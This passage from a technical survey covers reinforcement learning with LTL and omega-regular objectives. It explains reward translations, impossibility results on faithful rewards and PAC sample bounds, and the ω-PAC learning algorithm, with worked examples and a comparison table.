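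Their main example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A loose electrical wire blocks the short route between two of them. The robot can take a long detour, or it can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. If it earns a reward for each completed round, the shorter route can be worth the risk. If completing rounds forever is a Büchi condition that takes priority, the robot takes the detour.

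The translation uses two layers of the product. In the first, the agent collects ordinary rewards and moves to the second with probability 1 − λ at each step, which has the same effect as discounting by λ. In the second, it gets no reward until the ζ coin toss succeeds, when it gets a large bonus f. If f is large enough, no gain in ordinary reward can make up for a lower chance of success. The required value of f, like that of ζ, depends on the unknown MDP. In nine examples with 6 to 1,254 product states, Q-learning took between 0.3 and 165 seconds, and the learned values matched those computed from the full model.

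An optimal strategy may not exist. If the letter a earns 1, b earns 0, and the agent must produce b infinitely often, it can always earn slightly more by postponing its first b. The method is therefore meant to get within any chosen distance of the best possible discounted reward.

### Learning without restarts

Most of these methods restart the environment after each episode, which is impossible for a system that learns during a single unbroken run. Kazemi and colleagues, who include three of the impossibility paper's six authors, developed a translation to average reward for this setting. Standard algorithms for average reward need an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The product of the environment and the automaton may lack this property even if the environment has it. For example, an automaton for "eventually only a or eventually only b", the language of the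 two-state example, may enter states for one of the two options and be unable to leave them.

Their remedy is to add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and incurs a penalty. Every accepting transition gives a reward of 1. Suppose every positional strategy that keeps resetting forever resets in at least 2 percent of its steps. A penalty of more than 50 then makes the average reward of any such strategy negative, so none of them can be optimal. The right penalty also depends on the unknown environment.

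Rewarding accepting transitions failed in "riskReward" but works here under two restrictions. The agent must be able to reach every state of the environment from every other, and the requirement must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a successful run leaves it successful. Then the best chance of success is either 0 or 1, and no early mistake is final. "Never enter b" is not an absolute liveness property, but the class still includes objectives that need arbitrarily many Rabin pairs.

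The guarantee covers only positional strategies on the product. A strategy with unlimited memory could reset after one step, then after two more, then three more, and so on. Its resets become so rare that the penalties vanish from the average. But it never stops resetting, and it can fail the requirement while earning the same average reward as a successful strategy.

In experiments with Differential Q-learning, an average-reward algorithm, the method reliably found optimal strategies in a single unbroken run, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the agent could not move freely around the product. When the earlier methods were allowed to restart, their training times were comparable to those of the new method without restarts.

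## How results from other groups differ

The translations in the previous section use parameters such as ζ, whose safe values depend on probabilities the learner does not know. Other groups have proved limits on learning omega-regular objectives, but those limits have different causes and remedies from the Rabin theorem's.

### No sample size is always enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked how much experience an agent needs before anyone can trust what it has learned. Their standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a strategy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

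They proved that an LTL objective has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always decides whether a run meets it. "Stay in a for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach h" is not, because a run that has not reached h may still do so later.

Their proof for "eventually reach h" uses two MDPs. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions, each of which keeps it in g with probability 1 − p. In the first MDP, action a₁ leads to h with probability p and action a₂ leads to a dead end q with probability p. In the second MDP, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always chooses the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep trying. But the agent does not initially know which MDP it is in, and it can find out only by leaving g.

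1. As long as the agent has seen no exit from g, both MDPs produce the same data with the same probability.
2. Every run eventually leaves g, and the action that takes it out leads to h in exactly one of the MDPs. A strategy that succeeds with probability v in one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − v in the other. For ε below 1/2, no strategy is good enough in both.
3. So in at least one of the MDPs, an algorithm that has seen no exit returns a bad strategy with probability at least 1/2.
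4. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The algorithm's chance of failure in that MDP is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and the guarantee requires this to be at most δ.

Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 1,609 samples when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. Both MDPs have three states and two actions, so no formula in ε, δ and the size of the MDP can give an upper bound on N. The lower bound holds even for an agent that can try any action in any state at will.

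To extend the argument to every objective that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues convert the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. They show that the automaton must have an accepting cycle from which a run can still reach a rejecting one, or the reverse. They then label the states so that the agent follows the first cycle while it waits in g, and only one of the two exits leads to the other cycle. The requirement on the four-cell grid is not finitary, since an agent resting in g₀ can still enter b at any later time. Yang and colleagues use the Rabin automaton only to analyse the formula, and their argument involves no rewards.

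The same paper tests 15 algorithms, each of which pairs one of five ways of assigning rewards with one of three standard learning algorithms. The five ways include the 2014 rewards, the ζ coin toss and two later variants of it. The experiments on one of the two MDPs used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they estimated the probability of learning a strategy within 0.1 of the optimum, with a standard error of at most 0.01.

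For each p, this probability rose from 0 to 1 as the sample size grew, but the agent needed more samples to reach 0.9 when p was smaller. Over the tested range, the theoretical minimum rises from 16 samples to 1,609. The paper reports the same pattern for the other algorithms and for a version of the 2014 grid in which the agent often fails to move. These algorithms can learn the right strategy in each of these environments, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take, because p is unknown.

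### Rewards fixed before the probabilities are known

Alur, Bansal and colleagues introduced optimality-preserving translations in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Le and colleagues later used the same notion. Such a translation requires the designer to fix the rewards before knowing the transition probabilities, and the rewards must lead to an optimal strategy whatever those probabilities are.

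For discounted rewards, this is impossible even when the objective is only to reach a goal. Suppose one action reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. A second action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. The second action is better because it reaches the goal with certainty. But if every step in the goal earns 1 and the discount factor λ is 0.9, the first action is worth 8.1 and the second about 0.74. Raising λ to 0.9999 corrects the ranking, but if the chance of leaving the waiting state is 0.00001 per step, the first action again has the higher value.

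Alur and colleagues show that no other choice of rewards avoids this problem. If the waiting state has no exit, the first action is correct, so its discounted reward must be higher by some margin. Nearly all of a discounted sum comes from an initial stretch of the run, so a sufficiently rare exit hardly changes the margin, even though it makes the second action correct. The proof covers reward machines of any size, and even rewards that depend on the entire history.

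Long-run averages avoid this difficulty. A reward machine with two states can give a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has reached the goal, and the expected average then equals the probability of reaching it. However, Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine that reads only labels works in all environments for "b infinitely often". The simplest machine, which gives 1 for each b, fails because the average depends on how often b occurs, as in the earlier example with accepting steps.

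A larger machine also fails, but only when b is rarer. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 on each of the 100 steps after a b. An agent that is certain to see b every tenth step earns an average of 1, but one that is certain to see it every thousandth step earns only 0.1. That is still less than an agent with an even chance of seeing b all the time earns. In the general proof, a run in which b always occurs must earn more than one in which it never does. For most of a run, a finite machine cannot distinguish very rare b's from none, so a run with very rare b's earns an average close to that of a run without any.

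None of this contradicts the Büchi translations in the previous section, because their parameters may depend on the MDP. Alur and colleagues describe the ζ coin toss as a family of reductions, one for each parameter value, and say its main drawback is that it depends on unknown probabilities. A designer who knows the MDP can likewise replace the 100 steps in the example above with a number large enough for that MDP.

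Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to restrict the environments. The counterexample for "b infinitely often" needs a dead end, which the agent may enter by chance and after which it never sees b again. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues exclude dead ends in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the same assumption as the group's 2025 paper. They can then translate all absolute liveness properties, including "b infinitely often", to average reward.

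Alur and colleagues also explain why discounted rewards are a poor match for logical requirements. Suppose an action keeps the agent in a safe state with probability 1 or with probability 0.999999. If the agent keeps repeating the action, it stays safe forever in the first case but is certain to leave the safe state eventually in the second, so the chance of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. If each safe step earns 1 and λ = 0.99, the discounted value drops only from 100 to 99.99. An agent that estimates probabilities from samples will always make small errors, and a small error can greatly change the calculated chance of meeting a safety requirement. Alur and colleagues used this to give their own proof that safety objectives have no PAC algorithm. Yang and colleagues, working at the same time, proved the stronger result that this holds for every LTL objective that is not finitary.

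### Rewards that read the environment's states

In 2024, Le and colleagues answered the open question of whether reward machines could work for average rewards if they read the environment's states as well as its labels. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, also contains a negative result about rewards without memory.

Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. In the start state, action a keeps the car where it is and action b takes it to the station, from which it returns to the start. Every successful strategy eventually repeats a forever, so its average reward is the reward the designer assigns to a. A car that never visits the station earns the same average, so no reward on the environment's own transitions can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. Discounted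 rewards also fail, because they always have an optimal positional strategy, and a positional strategy here visits the station either never or repeatedly.

An automaton with three states can supply the missing memory by recording whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. On the product, a reward of 1 at every step in the "one visit" state is faithful. Hahn and colleagues prove their Rabin theorem for the product, where the agent and the rewards already have the automaton's memory. They show that for some automata this memory is still not enough for a faithful reward.

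Le and colleagues then construct a reward machine that preserves optimality for every omega-regular objective. Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. This is enough to find regions of the product where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the objective, and to fix one action for each state in them. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step in these regions while the agent follows the fixed actions, and 0 forever after it deviates. A run's average reward is therefore 1 if it settles in one of the regions without deviating, and 0 otherwise. A strategy's expected average reward can't exceed its probability of satisfying the objective, and the best strategy can reach that limit.

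If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to discover them. It records every transition it has observed, computes the regions from that record, and gives an agent that has deviated another chance whenever a new transition appears. An agent that keeps circulating in a region will, with probability 1, eventually take every transition in it, so the machine eventually computes that region correctly. This method can require a very large machine. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has up to 200 possible transitions, and the machine may need a separate state for each of the 2²⁰⁰ sets of them.

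This construction is compatible with the 2022 theorem because its rewards may depend on more than the automaton's current step. In the two-room environment, a machine that also reads the environment's state can reward a different loop in each room. The construction is also compatible with the result about "b infinitely often", which concerns machines that read only labels.

The same paper shows that an agent can learn optimal strategies in the limit, which Alur and colleagues had also left open. In round k, the learning algorithm runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, precision 1/k and failure probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities sum to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every strategy the algorithm returns is optimal for the average reward, and hence for the objective. But no one can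 tell when that round has come, so the result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

### Comparing the limits

| Result | What is impossible | Does unlimited data help? | Does extra memory help? | Does knowing the environment help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | a faithful memoryless reward for every Rabin automaton | no | yes | not if it only sets the parameters |
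| Yang and colleagues | a PAC guarantee for an LTL objective that is not finitary | yes, but only in the limit | no | yes |
| Alur and colleagues, discounted | one reward machine that is right for reachability under all probabilities | no | no | yes |
| Alur and colleagues, average | one label-based machine that is right for "b infinitely often" in all MDPs | no | not if the machine reads only labels | yes |
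| Le and colleagues | a reward on the MDP's own transitions for "exactly once" | no | yes | no |

The sample limit can apply even to objectives that avoid the Rabin limit, such as "eventually h". This objective has a Büchi automaton with two states, one for waiting and one that accepts forever once h has occurred. All accepting transitions come after success, so the ζ coin toss ranks strategies correctly for every ζ and in every MDP. Even with this correct translation, the agent has no PAC guarantee.

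The argument of Yang and colleagues also applies to every objective in which two accepting loops share a state and alternating between them is rejecting. A run can always switch from success to failure, so no fixed number of steps decides such an objective. But the rewards can fail even when a PAC guarantee is possible, so the lack of one does not explain their failure. In the two-room environment, every transition has probability 1/2 or 1. A learner given 1/2 as a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition can have a guarantee with a bounded number of samples, yet every memoryless reward on the three-state automaton still fails there.

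### A guarantee in exchange for knowledge

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), three of the impossibility paper's six authors, give such a guarantee in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Their learner is also given the ε-recurrence time T. Under any positional strategy, a run of T steps must, with probability at least 1 − ε, enter a set of states that it can never leave and visit every state in that set at least twice. After T steps, the learner has therefore probably seen what the run will do forever. In the pair of MDPs from Yang and colleagues, T is about 3,000 for ε = 0.05 and p = 0.001. It grows without limit as p shrinks, so supplying T in effect rules out very small values of p.

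The algorithm, ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It assumes that taking an action in a state guarantees success until it has tried that action there k times. It computes the best strategy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps from the start, updates the model and repeats. The optimism leads the agent to explore actions it has not tried enough. The algorithm stops when its current strategy can reach, within T steps, only actions it has tried at least k times in the given state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final strategy is within 6ε of the optimum, and the required number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the MDP.

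The guarantee requires many samples. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid with a trap had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and 4 actions. With T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and guarantees only a strategy within 0.3 of the optimum. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal strategy. In a second experiment, on a chain of 8 states, much smaller values of k were usually enough. They conclude that their bounds could be tightened.

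If T is unknown, a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities also gives an upper bound on T, but a very loose one. On the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. Knowing only which transitions are possible is not enough in general. It would be enough for the pair of MDPs from Yang and colleagues, but not for a variant in which both actions can lead to both h and q and only the odds differ. In that variant, the agent still has to wait for exits from g to learn which action has the better odds.

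ω-PAC can use a deterministic Rabin automaton directly, without the extra copies that the Büchi translation needs. Perez and colleagues point out that the 2022 theorem does not stand in the way, because their algorithm learns a model of the environment and plans on it. A planner can compute a strategy that is optimal for a Rabin condition in time polynomial in the size of the product, and it needs no rewards to do so.
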